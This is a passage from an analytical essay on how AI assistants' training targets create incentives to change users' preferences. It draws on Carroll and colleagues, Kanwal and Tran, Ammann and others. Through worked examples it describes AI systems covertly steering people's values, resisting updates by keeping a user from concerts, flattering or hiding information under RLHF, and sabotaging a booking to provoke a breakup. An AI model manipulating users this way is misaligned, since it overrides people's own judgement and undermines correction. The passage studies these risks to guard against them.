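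One action can therefore change both the world and the person. If an assistant drives Ines to a council meeting, she ends up in a different building and may also come home caring more about her town. Each condition also has a score for every possible step, including steps that happen while she is in a different condition. So the model can represent the view Ines holds at thirty about what should happen to the woods when she is two hundred.

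The condition $\theta$ includes hunger, mistaken beliefs and biases as well as values. This is because the researchers define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer about her evaluations at that moment, and such methods pick up all of these. The researchers think it would be strange to say that someone's reward function has changed because she has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want another, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate such effects from preferences. An AI using this model with existing learning methods could therefore mistake a temporary state, such as being full, for a change in values.

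In the model, an AI influences a person if the likely course of her reward functions differs from what it would have been if the AI had always done nothing. A target creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under that target influences her. Neither definition requires the AI to intend this. An AI rewarded only for acting at random would count as influencing her if its actions changed her reward functions.

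These definitions need a clear account of what counts as doing nothing. A recommender system has to show people something, and in one example the researchers treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. For Ines's assistant, doing nothing might mean falling silent after 170 years of daily conversation, which would probably change her a good deal.

### Bob and Diana

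The main example in Carroll and colleagues is about Bob, who has no interest in conspiracy theories. If his AI shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then stops, he goes back to normal. The scores for each step are:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judged by Bob's ordinary values | 10 | −100 |
| Judged by his values as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

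Ordinary Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theory material, even if he came to believe it, while Bob the conspiracy theorist wants the AI always to show it to him, even if he stopped believing it. The researchers call this problem normatively ambiguous because no single policy is optimal under every reward function Bob could come to have.

Most people would side with ordinary Bob. Diana, tired and scrolling on the couch, doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. If it does, she feels energetic and wants it to nudge her in future, even when she is tired and would object. In her case, many people would side with energetic Diana, though some would find the nudges paternalistic.

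Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, so a formula that uses only the scores and the probabilities can't imply that the AI should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. Each case may still have a right answer, but it has to depend on something else, such as whether the person was thinking clearly or how the AI brought the change about.

Someone who treats Bob's state of mind as just another fact about the world, and uses a single reward function that takes it into account, must still choose between his two sets of values. The researchers prove that any problem of this kind can be turned into an ordinary Markov decision process, but only after someone has chosen a target.

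### Judging each period by the values of the time

Let $R_\theta(t)$ be the score that a person in condition $\theta$ gives to step $t$. The real-time target tells the AI to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(t)$$

where $H$ is the horizon. The idea is that whoever lives through a moment should be the judge of it. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues thought that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards, came closest to this target. Their rewards are clicks and other engagement, which reflect what users like at the time.

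If Bob's AI does nothing, it scores $10H$. If it shows him conspiracy theories throughout, it loses 100 on the first step, because he hasn't changed yet, and gains 100 on every step after that:

$$-100+100(H-1)=100H-200$$

Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and the conspiracy theories score 0. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30 and the conspiracy theories score 100, so the AI should convert him.

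The paper's first theorem shows when this happens more generally. It considers a deterministic setting in which a person has two possible sets of values. She moves from the first to the second only if the AI takes a particular action, and she can never move back. If the AI can get a higher long-run average score per step by changing her than by leaving her as she is, then every optimal policy under the real-time target changes her when the horizon is long enough. Changing her may lower the score at first, but the gain keeps accumulating over the horizon and eventually exceeds that loss.

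Oskar has three possible sets of values and drifts from forests to music by himself, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but similar arithmetic applies. If the AI follows his drift, the first century scores 10 and each later one 8. If it steers him towards easy pleasures, the first century scores 0 and each later one 10. With $N$ later centuries, steering wins when

$$10N>10+8N$$

which means when $N$ is more than 5. Over four centuries in all, following wins by 34 to 30. With five later centuries the plans tie at 50, and with six steering wins by 60 to 58. Over fourteen centuries, steering wins by 130 to 114.

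So the same AI, with the same target, could serve Oskar well if he lived for four centuries but have a reason to change what he wants if he were going to live for fourteen. The theorem doesn't give the lifespan needed for this, and it may be longer than anyone lives. If the forest-lover scored the century of steering at −100 instead of 0, it would take more than 55 later centuries for steering to score higher than not steering.

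That protection depends on how Oskar reports his objections. Ordinary Bob could likewise protect himself by reporting a larger objection as the horizon grew. But Bob the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response, and the researchers point out that this contest would never reach a stable outcome.

The real-time target can also recommend a change that the person opposes both before and after it happens. In another of their examples, a person with her original values gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. With her new values, she gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. She would rather be left alone under either set of values. But over three steps, leaving her alone scores 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

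If the numbers came from ratings, the AI may only have made her rate things more generously. A defender of the target could fairly say that she is better off if the numbers measured how well her life was going, because everything is worth more to her once she has changed.

### Judging by the last values or the first

The final-values target scores every step by the values the person ends up with:

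$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(t)$$

This target is appealing because people often understand their lives better in hindsight. But if the AI can choose which future self looks back, the person's earlier objections have no effect. This can happen in a single step, as with Bob, who later rates the step 100 if the AI converts him but only 10 if it leaves him alone.

According to Carroll and colleagues, this resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. People judge an answer after reading it, so the answer can affect their judgement. They suggest that this may help explain why language models flatter people and sometimes hide information from them. They acknowledge that applying the idea of preference change to someone reading one answer is a stretch. A simpler explanation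 for some of the flattery is that people already liked being flattered.

The initial-values target goes to the other extreme:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(t)$$

An AI may have reason to change someone's values even if the new values never count, because changing a person may be the best way to get what he wanted at first. Derek, the would-be poet, is an example. His AI should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though as a poet he rates every step −10.

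The target can also produce lock-in. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns his values, then under this target the AI should keep feeding him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers by chance, it should convert him again. In a less dramatic case, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and initially endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot learns to encourage them, though he might otherwise have come to question them.

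Charlie's chatbot learns once what he wants, then trains on long simulated conversations scored by that fixed standard. The researchers thought this training would resemble the initial-values target. They thought inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do, would also resemble it if people's values didn't change while they were being observed.

### Using the life without the AI as a guide

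Two of the targets use the values the person would have had if the AI had done nothing. The natural-shifts target judges each step by those values:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta}P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\text{AI does nothing})\,R_\theta(t)$$

Judging an AI by the values a person would have if it did nothing lets people's values develop without rewarding the AI for satisfying values that it created. Carroll and colleagues compare this target to research proposals from 2022, not to an established training method. It doesn't remove every incentive for influence. Derek would go on wanting to be a poet if his AI did nothing, so this target would still have the AI make him one and ignore how he feels about it afterwards.

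Another problem is that people left to themselves don't always change for the better. If a man would have grown bitter by sixty without his AI, this target measures how well the AI serves him in his sixties by what the bitter man would have wanted. If the AI helps him become kinder, it gets credit for satisfying his kinder wishes only where the bitter man would have shared them.

The constrained real-time target uses the same formula as the real-time target but allows only policies $\pi$ that leave the course of the person's values as it would have been:

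$$P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)=P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\text{AI does nothing})$$

Once the AI can't gain by changing people, it seems safer to let them judge each period as they live it. But almost anything useful the AI does might change someone a little, and in most of the paper's examples, only doing nothing passes. The researchers proposed this target themselves and named no existing training method that resembles it.

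### One step at a time, or one privileged set of values

Under the myopic target, the AI chooses each action to maximise $R_{\theta_t}(t)$ and ignores everything after the current step. It therefore can't plan to change someone now in order to please them later. It can still change them by accident, or because the change immediately increases the reward. It is also a poor planner, because it gives no weight to later benefits, such as the oak that grows from a planted acorn.

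Carroll and colleagues judged that most recommender systems in use in 2024 were closest to this target. They also put RLHF here, although they had compared it to the final-values target too. Which target fits better depends on what counts as a step. RLHF resembles the final-values target if each word or part of a word is a step, because a person judges the whole sequence at the end. If the whole answer is one step, the AI maximises only that step's score, which matches the target described here.

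The privileged target picks one set of values $\theta^*$ and uses it throughout:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta^*}(t)$$

If one set of values is the right one, it makes sense to use it. The researchers include in this category methods that try to correct for people's biases and proposals to serve the preferences a person would have under ideal conditions. But somebody has to pick the values, and even if they choose well, the person may not keep them. For example, serving Derek's ambition turns him into someone who no longer has it.

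### Never worse than doing nothing

The last target avoids picking. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected total score of a policy when condition $\theta$ judges the whole course. A policy is allowed only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\geq EU_\theta(\text{doing nothing})\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta$$

where a condition is reachable if some policy gives the person a chance of ending up in it. Among the allowed policies, the AI must then choose one that no other allowed policy improves on for one condition without making things worse for another. Carroll and colleagues call this target ParetoUD, short for "Pareto efficient and unambiguously desirable". It is their own proposal, and it extends a test Pettigrew suggested for nudges, that people should approve of a nudge both before and after it.

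The target succeeds in the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher and whom the AI could persuade to do either. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both, like Taylor now, would rather have either career than stay undecided. The target therefore allows the AI to influence Taylor and rules out doing nothing. Because the target never compares one self's scores with another's, it doesn't have to put different selves on one scale.

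People's possible selves seldom agree this well. Under this target, neither Bob's AI nor Diana's may do anything. Kanwal and Tran object that the target would probably recommend inaction in most real situations, because doing nothing always meets its standard. Doing nothing always passes the comparison with itself, but Taylor's case shows that the AI must sometimes choose something better. Their practical worry still seems right, since a person with a long life ahead has many possible selves, and any one of them can block a plan.

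### Oskar under the eight targets

Over four centuries, five of the targets score the four plans for Oskar as follows:

| Target | Nothing | Forest | Following | Steering | Best plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Real-time | 12 | 16 | 34 | 30 | Following |
| Final-values | 12 | 8 | 26 | 40 | Steering |
| Initial-values | 12 | 40 | 13 | 0 | Forest |
| Natural-shifts | 12 | 16 | 34 | 0 | Following |
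| Constrained real-time | 12 | 16 | 34 | Not allowed | Following |

If each step is a century, the myopic target also leads to following, because the forest-lover rates restoring forest highest and the music-lover rates supporting music highest. The privileged target leads to forest if someone picks the forest-lover's values, following if they pick the music-lover's, and steering if they pick the contented Oskar's.

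Following comes first in three rows of the table, but each result depends on a convenient feature of the example. Under the real-time target, following comes first because he dies before steering would have scored higher. Under natural-shifts, it comes first because he drifts towards something harmless. If he had been going to drift towards cruelty, the AI would have helped him be cruel. Following satisfies the constrained target only because the example assumes that three centuries of help with his music don't affect how much he loves it.

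Under the last target, the AI has to do nothing. Each of Oskar's possible selves gives doing nothing a score of 12, and every other option scores lower with at least one of them. The music-lover gives restoring forest throughout only 8, and the forest-lover gives steering 0. The forest-lover and the music-lover both prefer following to doing nothing, giving it 13 and 26, but it fails because the contented Oskar would give it only 6.

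The contented Oskar will exist only if the AI steers Oskar towards becoming him, but his values count because the AI could bring them about. They can therefore rule out a plan that every self Oskar might become without steering would welcome. As a result, an AI with more ways to change Oskar may have fewer ways to help him. Following would pass if only the values Oskar would develop by himself counted, but then someone would have to decide which possible selves to ignore, and the target was meant to avoid that decision.

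The result also depends on having only four plans. Suppose the AI could spend one century on forest, one on music, one on steering and one doing nothing. The forest-lover would score this mixture 14, the music-lover 13 and the contented Oskar 15, so it would pass. The AI could then do something for Oskar, but it would spend one of the four centuries on pleasures that neither the forest-lover nor the music-lover values.

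### How far the comparisons with real training go

Carroll and colleagues describe their comparisons with training methods as informal. The comparisons assume that the AI can tell a person's condition from the context, that people in the same condition change in the same ways, and that training covers the full range of people and conditions. Without these assumptions, the AI learns a mixture of many people's judgements made in many conditions, and this mixture works like a privileged target that nobody deliberately chose. The researchers also assume that the AI already knows how people's values will change, which no real system does.

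Some of this has changed since 2024. RLHF is still "arguably the most common approach" to alignment, according to Tomašev and colleagues, so the comparisons with the final-values and myopic targets probably remain relevant. But they also describe a shift towards assistants that remember past conversations and keep adapting their model of the user. Such an assistant has much more information about the user than a system that sees one question. If developers also train it on users' satisfaction over months or years, it will be closer to the real-time target over a long horizon, where the incentive to change people is strongest.

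### Shorter horizons

Shortening an AI's horizon can remove its incentive to influence what people want. An AI that always looks four centuries ahead never steers Oskar. Following scores 34 points to steering's 30 while he loves forests, and 32 to 30 once he loves music. With a horizon of six centuries, the two tie at first. After his preference drifts to music, steering scores 50 to following's 48, because the first century of steering now gives up only 8 points of music instead of 10 points of forest.

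A short horizon also prevents an AI from planning kinds of influence that take longer than that horizon. But Carroll and colleagues show that it can make other kinds worse, because the AI doesn't account for their delayed harms. For example, clickbait gets more clicks at first but later makes users trust the site less. A recommender that looks one step ahead always chooses it, while one that looks further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, though a system that plans further ahead might also learn to addict people.

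Either shortening or lengthening an AI's planning horizon may give it an incentive to influence people. In one of the paper's examples, doing nothing scores 1 on every step. Influencing the person scores −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Influence is the better plan for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and doing nothing is better for anything shorter or longer. A developer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 to prevent influence would therefore make influence the better plan.

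It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, picking the one it predicted would lead to the most watching over the whole session. Suppose a company repeatedly uses such a system and retrains its predictions on the results. The researchers show that, if the predictions become accurate enough and users' behaviour doesn't shift for other reasons, the system approaches the policy that a long-term planner would choose, even though the company might believe the system has no foresight.

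### Retraining and dynamic alignment

Another reply is to keep updating the AI as people change. This is dynamic alignment, which aligns an AI with whatever people currently want, whereas static alignment aligns it with what they wanted when it was trained. If people come to care more about harm to animals, a dynamically aligned AI will take more care to avoid it, while a statically aligned one will go on as before.

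Static alignment is probably easier to achieve, because the AI learns a fixed set of wants and doesn't need to monitor people for changes. Developers may also struggle to tell which kind they have built, since both behave the same way until people change their minds. With dynamic alignment, people can correct the AI just by wanting something different, which seems close to essential for a client who may live for centuries.

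However, "whatever Oskar wants now" can mean two things. An AI might aim for Oskar to get what he wants throughout his life, whatever that turns out to be. This real-time target may give the AI a reason to make him easier to please. Or the AI might plan entirely by his present values, check them again later, and make a new plan if they have changed.

The second version works well for Oskar. Like weights that always favour his present self, it leads the AI to follow his preferences as they drift. This holds however long he lives, because neither the forest-lover nor the music-lover sees any value in steering. It is the most promising of the replies and roughly what people expect from a good human assistant.

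Regularly retraining an AI on a person's current preferences still fails Derek, according to Carroll and colleagues. His AI pushes him into poetry while he longs to be a poet, and stops only once he hates it. Retraining also doesn't help Bob if he has already become a conspiracy theorist. Each time the AI checks, he says he wants more conspiracy theories, so the AI keeps doing what it was already doing. Regular updates can correct an AI that has fallen behind a person's values, but the AI can't learn from them whether the person should have changed.

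The AI might also take its future updates into account. By the forest-lover's values, four centuries of forest score 40, while following Oskar's values as they change scores 13. If the AI plans entirely by the forest-lover's values and can foresee that it will switch to music once Oskar changes, it can gain 27 points by preventing the change, for instance by keeping him away from concerts. To avoid this incentive, an AI that plans by present values has to plan as if it will never be updated, while still accepting every update.

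### Limits instead of a target

Kanwal and Tran, whose 2026 paper builds on this model, think AI will inevitably influence people's preferences. They would have the AI aim at its best estimate of a person's lifetime well-being, within limits on how it may change her. This resembles the constrained real-time target, but it allows the AI to influence people within those limits.

One limit concerns conflict between the layers of what a person wants, from passing urges to lasting values. Let $D_{\text{coh}}$ measure how much those layers disagree at a given time. The total over the whole course must stay below a tolerance:

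$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t,s_t)\leq\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the person's situation and beliefs, and $\gamma$ lets conflict far in the future count for less. An AI that kept tempting Ines to spend the money she had saved for her woods could break this limit. Another limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person, looking back at the end, not be too dissatisfied with how things went.

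Steering Oskar could satisfy both requirements. The contented Oskar has few conflicts, because he wants easy pleasures and gets them, and he looks back on the whole course with complete approval. Reflective endorsement makes the final-values target a minimum standard, so an AI that can choose the final self can meet it in the same way. The limit also counts against an AI that serves people well if they happen to end up bitter. Kanwal and Tran's other requirements include protection against manipulation, and preventing the steering in Oskar's case would depend mostly on that one.

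## Telling acceptable from unacceptable changes of value

Oskar would end up delighted whether an AI steered him towards easy pleasures or helped him become a musician. To forbid the first and allow the second, developers need a way to recognise which changes of value are a person's own.

Suppose Ines could go from the same starting values to the same final values in two ways. In the council case, she joins the town council at eighty to save a footpath and slowly comes to care about the town. In the persuasion case, she never joins. Her AI works out that she would be easier to satisfy if she loved the town, so it chooses what she reads and talks to her most evenings about families with nowhere to live, using whatever moves her. It never says anything false, but it doesn't tell her what it is doing.

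Either way, Ines at two hundred wants the woods cleared. She then learns exactly how she came to change, and she is glad of it. Most people would still object to the persuasion case. Four criteria might explain why, with these results:

| Criterion | Council case | Persuasion case |
|---|---|---|
| Her earlier self would accept the process | Yes, unless she knows where it leads | No |
| Her later self endorses the change | Yes | Yes |
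| An idealised Ines would endorse it | Depends how one idealises her | Depends how one idealises her |
| The process left her reasoning and alternatives intact | Mostly | Mostly not |

### Would the earlier self accept it?

If asked at thirty, Ines would probably not mind working with her neighbours for a century and letting her opinions change along the way, but she would refuse to let her AI secretly work on her feelings every evening. So far the criterion gives the right answers.

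But if she also hears that both processes end with bulldozers in her woods, she refuses both. The criterion therefore separates the two cases only if nobody tells her the outcome, which is what she would most want to know. It is reasonable to judge a process partly by where it leads, as people do when they refuse a first cigarette, though a defender of the criterion could say that she should judge the process and ignore the outcome.

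The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different difficulty. People can't assess some experiences, such as parenthood, before they have them. Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted and say they love it, but that no human could understand why. Their advice is hard to use because they now have the tastes of vampires. Paul concludes that such choices don't fit the usual picture of rational decision, in which a person works out how much she would value each outcome. She suggests that people might choose partly by whether they want to find out who they would become.

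If Paul is right, Ines at thirty can't properly assess a life spent belonging to a town, because she has never had one. In the persuasion case, her AI could excuse persuading her secretly by saying she didn't know what she was turning down. But she does know what it is like when someone manages her behind her back, so her refusal of secret persuasion can count even if her opinion of town life doesn't.

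Agnes Callard, another philosopher, is more optimistic about choosing new values. A student may take a music class because she suspects that there is something valuable in symphonies that she can't hear yet. Callard calls this a proleptic reason, one based on a value that the person only partly grasps. She argues that the effort to acquire such a value, which she calls aspiration, can be rational. When someone aspires, her earlier self not only accepts the change but tries to bring it about.

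This doesn't fit the council case well, because Ines joined over a footpath and not because she suspected that she was missing something. People pick up many of their values while they are busy with something else, so a rule that accepted only aspiration would reject too many acceptable changes. Her AI could also create the suspicion by spending a winter hinting that she had missed out on company, and she might then join the council as a sincere aspirant.

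The AI could ask each self to accept only the next few years of change, but this might not tell the two cases apart. Ines on the council would keep saying yes. Ines in the persuasion case might also say yes if her AI asked whether she would like more stories about the town, because a little persuasion would already have made her slightly different from the person who would have refused.

### Does the later self endorse it?

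Both versions of Ines approve at two hundred, so we can't use her later approval to tell the cases apart. In an extreme example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, anyone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him believe the brainwashing had shown him what really matters.

Later disapproval is better evidence than later approval. If Ines learned about the evening talks and was furious, she would be objecting despite everything the AI had done to win her over. An assistant could therefore take her later objections seriously while giving her approval little weight.

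The reflective endorsement limit in Kanwal and Tran is a version of this criterion. With $\tau$ for the whole course, $T$ for the end time and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ for the most dissatisfaction allowed, it reads:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)\leq\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Her dissatisfaction is high if she would by then prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. Like steering Oskar, the persuasion case passes because the AI shaped the values used to judge it.

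The choice of $T$ causes a second problem. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their test is "horizon-relative". Unlike a school course, Ines's life has no obvious end. Suppose her dissatisfaction with losing the woods is 0 at age 200, 8 at 400, when she misses the trees, and 0 again at 600, when she has taken up sailing. If the tolerance is 3, clearing the woods passes the test at 200, fails at 400 and passes again at 600.

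They mention that one could instead average over a window of time. The average over the first two dates is 4, which fails, and the average over all three is about 2.7, which passes, so the result depends on where the window ends. They also suggest discounting later regret, but that gives the most weight to the earliest date, and somebody has to choose that date too.

Her death would be a poor choice of end time. The AI can't predict when she will die if her risk of death is the same every year, as Bostrom assumes, and there is no particular reason to let her opinions in her last year override those of the previous thousand. A fixed date known in advance would be worse, because an AI that had to satisfy only this test could ignore her objections for centuries and win her over shortly before the date.

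### Would an idealised self endorse it?

Perhaps the judge should be the person Ines would be if she knew more and thought more clearly. The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his request but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would want if he knew more. An AI has to extrapolate this volition, meaning work it out from what it knows about Fred.

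Yudkowsky applies the idea to humanity as a whole. An AI would act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Applied to one person, the proposal resembles the privileged target, except that the AI must work out the privileged values instead of receiving them from a developer.

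Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far an extrapolation can be trusted. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much the person's wishes contradict themselves, as when someone would complain whether or not she got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, so the distance is short. Ines at thirty would need a lot of persuading that her town deserved the land.

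Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should stop extrapolating where the friend would no longer readily agree, partly because humans are prone to interfering with others for their own good. He thinks an AI needs different precautions, because an AI that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it would hardly be helping him. *The self-unalignment problem* gives an example of an AI extrapolating too far. A user asks an assistant to choose a holiday for him and his partner. The assistant simulates years of his private thoughts and decides that he really wants to break up, so it books somewhere dreadful to start an argument.

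To test the two cases, suppose the AI extrapolates Ines at thirty. Giving her every fact about woods and towns may not be enough, because she could know all about town meetings without having made friends at one, so the extrapolation has to include experiences. She comes to love the town whether those experiences are a century on the council or a century of evening talks with her AI. Yudkowsky allows an extrapolation to leave out some social influences, such as trashy television, but the AI already needs to know which changes are acceptable to decide which influences to leave out.

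Carlsmith makes this objection by imagining a novel that contains no lies or logical mistakes. You are an altruist, and you know that reading it would turn you into an egoist. Should your idealised self read it? It looks like brainwashing to you now, but afterwards you would say that it had opened your eyes. The truthful stories the AI picks for Ines raise the same question.

Even an agreed reading list might not help, because the order could matter. An idealised Ines who spends a century in the woods before she joins the council might end up with different values from one who joins the council first. A being that knew everything might also be too strange to trust. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light between tiny mirrors and can't explain why. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather have happy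 puppies, and that isn't obviously a mistake.

One might let Ines decide how to idealise herself. If she decides with her present values, she may be torn about that too, and any mistake she makes will go uncorrected. If she decides with her idealised values, the method is circular, like using the best voting system to choose the best voting system. *The self-unalignment problem* likewise warns that bringing in people's preferences about their preferences may just move the conflict up a level. It considers extrapolated volition a step in the right direction, but far from something an engineer could build.

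A defender of idealisation can hope that most reasonable ways of idealising a person converge, and they don't need to agree completely. The idealised versions of Ines might disagree about the town but agree that a false rumour about diseased trees is no reason to clear the woods. One could also idealise in small steps, first improving her sleep and her information, then letting the improved Ines choose the next step. This seems useful for correcting obvious mistakes, but small steps can still lead in different directions. Correcting obvious mistakes also doesn't help tell the two cases apart, because they differ in how Ines changed.

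Carlsmith ends up treating idealised selves as advisers a person can choose to follow. An assistant would do better to treat them this way than to obey one of them on Ines's behalf. It could tell her what she might think after another century in the woods and let her decide what to make of it. The assistant would still influence her through its choice of advisers, but she could at least ask to hear from others.

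Yudkowsky also suggests giving distant selves more power to prevent things than to demand them. If our distant future selves will probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, he says, we needn't fill our lives with it, but we should stop people from destroying it. He was unsure whether this rule belonged in the AI's initial design, but it is useful for the woods. The possibility that Ines will come to love them isn't a strong reason for her AI to plant more, but it does strengthen the case for building on the fields instead.

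### Did the process leave her reasoning and alternatives intact?

The remaining criterion is how a person's values changed, regardless of whether anyone approves of the result. In *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns procedures, so a fairly elected government can be legitimate even if its policies are terrible.

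Ammann compares people who all come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Elsa's change seems wrong, even though she ends up with the same taste as Daniel. Ammann explains the difference by how far each of them directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

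By this criterion, the change in Ines's values is acceptable in the council case but not in the persuasion case. On the council, she could resign whenever she liked, and she presumably met people who argued for the woods as well as people who argued against them. In the persuasion case, she couldn't stop a process she didn't know about, and her AI controlled what she heard. Most people would want the two cases judged this way, and doing so doesn't require deciding whether towns are better than woods.

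Many real cases fall in between. Ammann's third jazz lover, Finley, had no interest in jazz until a recommender system kept showing them videos about it. Finley could have stopped watching, but the company had designed the system for its own profit, and such systems can be hard to stop using. Ines's AI could make the persuasion case more like Finley's by telling her that it meant to argue for the town and letting her turn the arguments off, although if it was persuasive enough, she might never want to turn them off.

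A change of value can be acceptable even if people can't stop it partway. Someone crossing a rope bridge may be safer if she can't turn round halfway, and many people who become parents are glad that they couldn't change their minds after a bad week. A strict rule about keeping alternatives open may be justified for an AI with great influence, but it would forbid some changes that nearly everyone involved would welcome.

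It is also hard to say what intact reasoning is. Carlsmith considers the idea that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever the message was. By this test, the evening talks look suspect, because Ines's AI could probably have used them to make her love motor racing. But the council case would be suspect too, because people also become attached to whichever town they live in. If Ines had lived in the next valley, she would have served on that council and loved that town.

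Kanwal and Tran try to put a number on influence. They compare the person's expected values under the AI's policy $\pi$ with her expected values under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, such as minimal intervention:

$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance between two sets of values. The gap must stay below a cap at every step, and the total over the whole course must stay within a budget:

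$$\Delta(t)\leq\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for all } t,\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\leq B$$

If Ines would have joined the council anyway, the gap in the council case is zero. In the persuasion case, she would otherwise have gone on loving the woods, so the gap is large. But if she went to her first council meeting only because the AI mentioned it in passing, the formula counts the whole next century of change as the AI's influence. And if she would have come to love the town at the same pace without the AI, the formula counts the influence of its secret campaign as zero. The formula is useful for measuring how far an AI moves a person from where she would have been, but it doesn't distinguish a helpful suggestion from a manipulative one.

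A long life also strains the budget. Suppose that one conversation shifts Ines's values by 0.01 and that the shift lasts. The gap then counts again every year:

$$0.01\times 60=0.6,\qquad 0.01\times 1400=14$$

With a budget of 1, the conversation would be allowed for someone with sixty years left to live but forbidden for someone with 1,400. The lasting shift could be no larger than about 0.0007 to stay within the budget over 1,400 years. Developers could raise the budget for longer lives, but then an AI could use up much of it within a few decades, limited only by the cap.

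Kanwal and Tran add a limit that concerns reasoning more directly. An AI may not increase, on average, the factual errors in the beliefs that a person's preferences depend on. If the stories about homeless families led Ines to think that half the town was sleeping outdoors, her AI would break this rule. It would not break the rule if she still had an accurate idea of the numbers but came to feel differently about them, because the rule covers factual mistakes, not moral disagreements.

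They would also have an AI protect a person's future options when it is unsure what she wants, which favours keeping the woods for now. But the limits can protect a bad status quo. Kanwal and Tran admit that leaving people alone is a poor baseline when addiction or discrimination has already shaped what they want.

Judging a change by the process that led to it works best on the two cases, though no formula here separates every acceptable change from every unacceptable one. Some of the questions about process have fairly clear answers, such as whether the AI told Ines what it was doing, whether she could have heard the other side, and whether she could have stopped.

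### Norms for an assistant

Developers might avoid choosing between a person's earlier and later selves by giving the AI a role with its own norms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI should follow the norms that suit its social role, and that the people affected should agree on those norms. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant instead of trying to satisfy someone's preferences as fully as possible.

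They arrive at this view partly because of cases like Ines's. If her preferences changed only because she learned more, an AI could aim at what she would want with full information. But when a person's values drift or she chooses to change them, the new values needn't be better informed than the old ones, so the AI can't use information to decide which to serve. They also doubt that splitting her into selves and weighting them would help, since this ignores the practical unity of a person's life.

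On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and it doesn't carry her preferences from one situation to another without good reason. If she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options and stays neutral about which is best. It lets her values grow through reflection, exploration or even drift, but doesn't manipulate her. It also respects other people, and may refuse to harm them.

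They argue that developers already do something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the people who compare a model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than reporting what they would like in their own lives. So the training teaches the model a standard for its job, even though researchers often describe it as alignment with human preferences.

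Norms for a role would help Ines's AI a good deal. It could follow her present instructions about her land, remind her of her old ones and refuse to campaign for either, without calculating whether her past or present self's satisfaction counts more. Human professionals such as solicitors already work this way. A solicitor changing a client's will checks that the client understands the change and that nobody is pressuring her, but doesn't try to maximise her combined satisfaction at forty and at eighty.

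But even with these norms, an assistant that lets values grow by acceptable means has to know which means are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely partly on Ammann's work here and agree that the line between acceptable and unacceptable changes isn't obvious. The solicitor has an easier task, because she looks for pressure from relatives and, unlike the assistant, hasn't been the client's main source of conversation for 170 years.

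Norms change too, and over several centuries they could change as much as Ines does. In the 1950s, many doctors thought it kind to hide a cancer diagnosis from a patient, which most doctors would now consider a serious wrong. The choice between initial and real-time values therefore applies to a whole society as well as to one person. If an assistant follows the norms of the year its developers trained it, it may treat people in ways that later generations find just as objectionable. If it follows whatever norms people currently accept, it may have a reason to encourage norms that are easy to follow.

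Moving the problem to norms has some advantages. Norms are public, so people can argue about them and compare what an assistant does with what it should do. An assistant that can talk one lonely client into almost anything will find it harder to change a rule that thousands of other people also rely on. This protection weakens if the same AI advises most of those people, since it could then shift the norms through many small conversations. It would be safer for people to agree on changes to the norms through an open procedure in which AI systems play a limited part.

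### OpenAI's Model Spec

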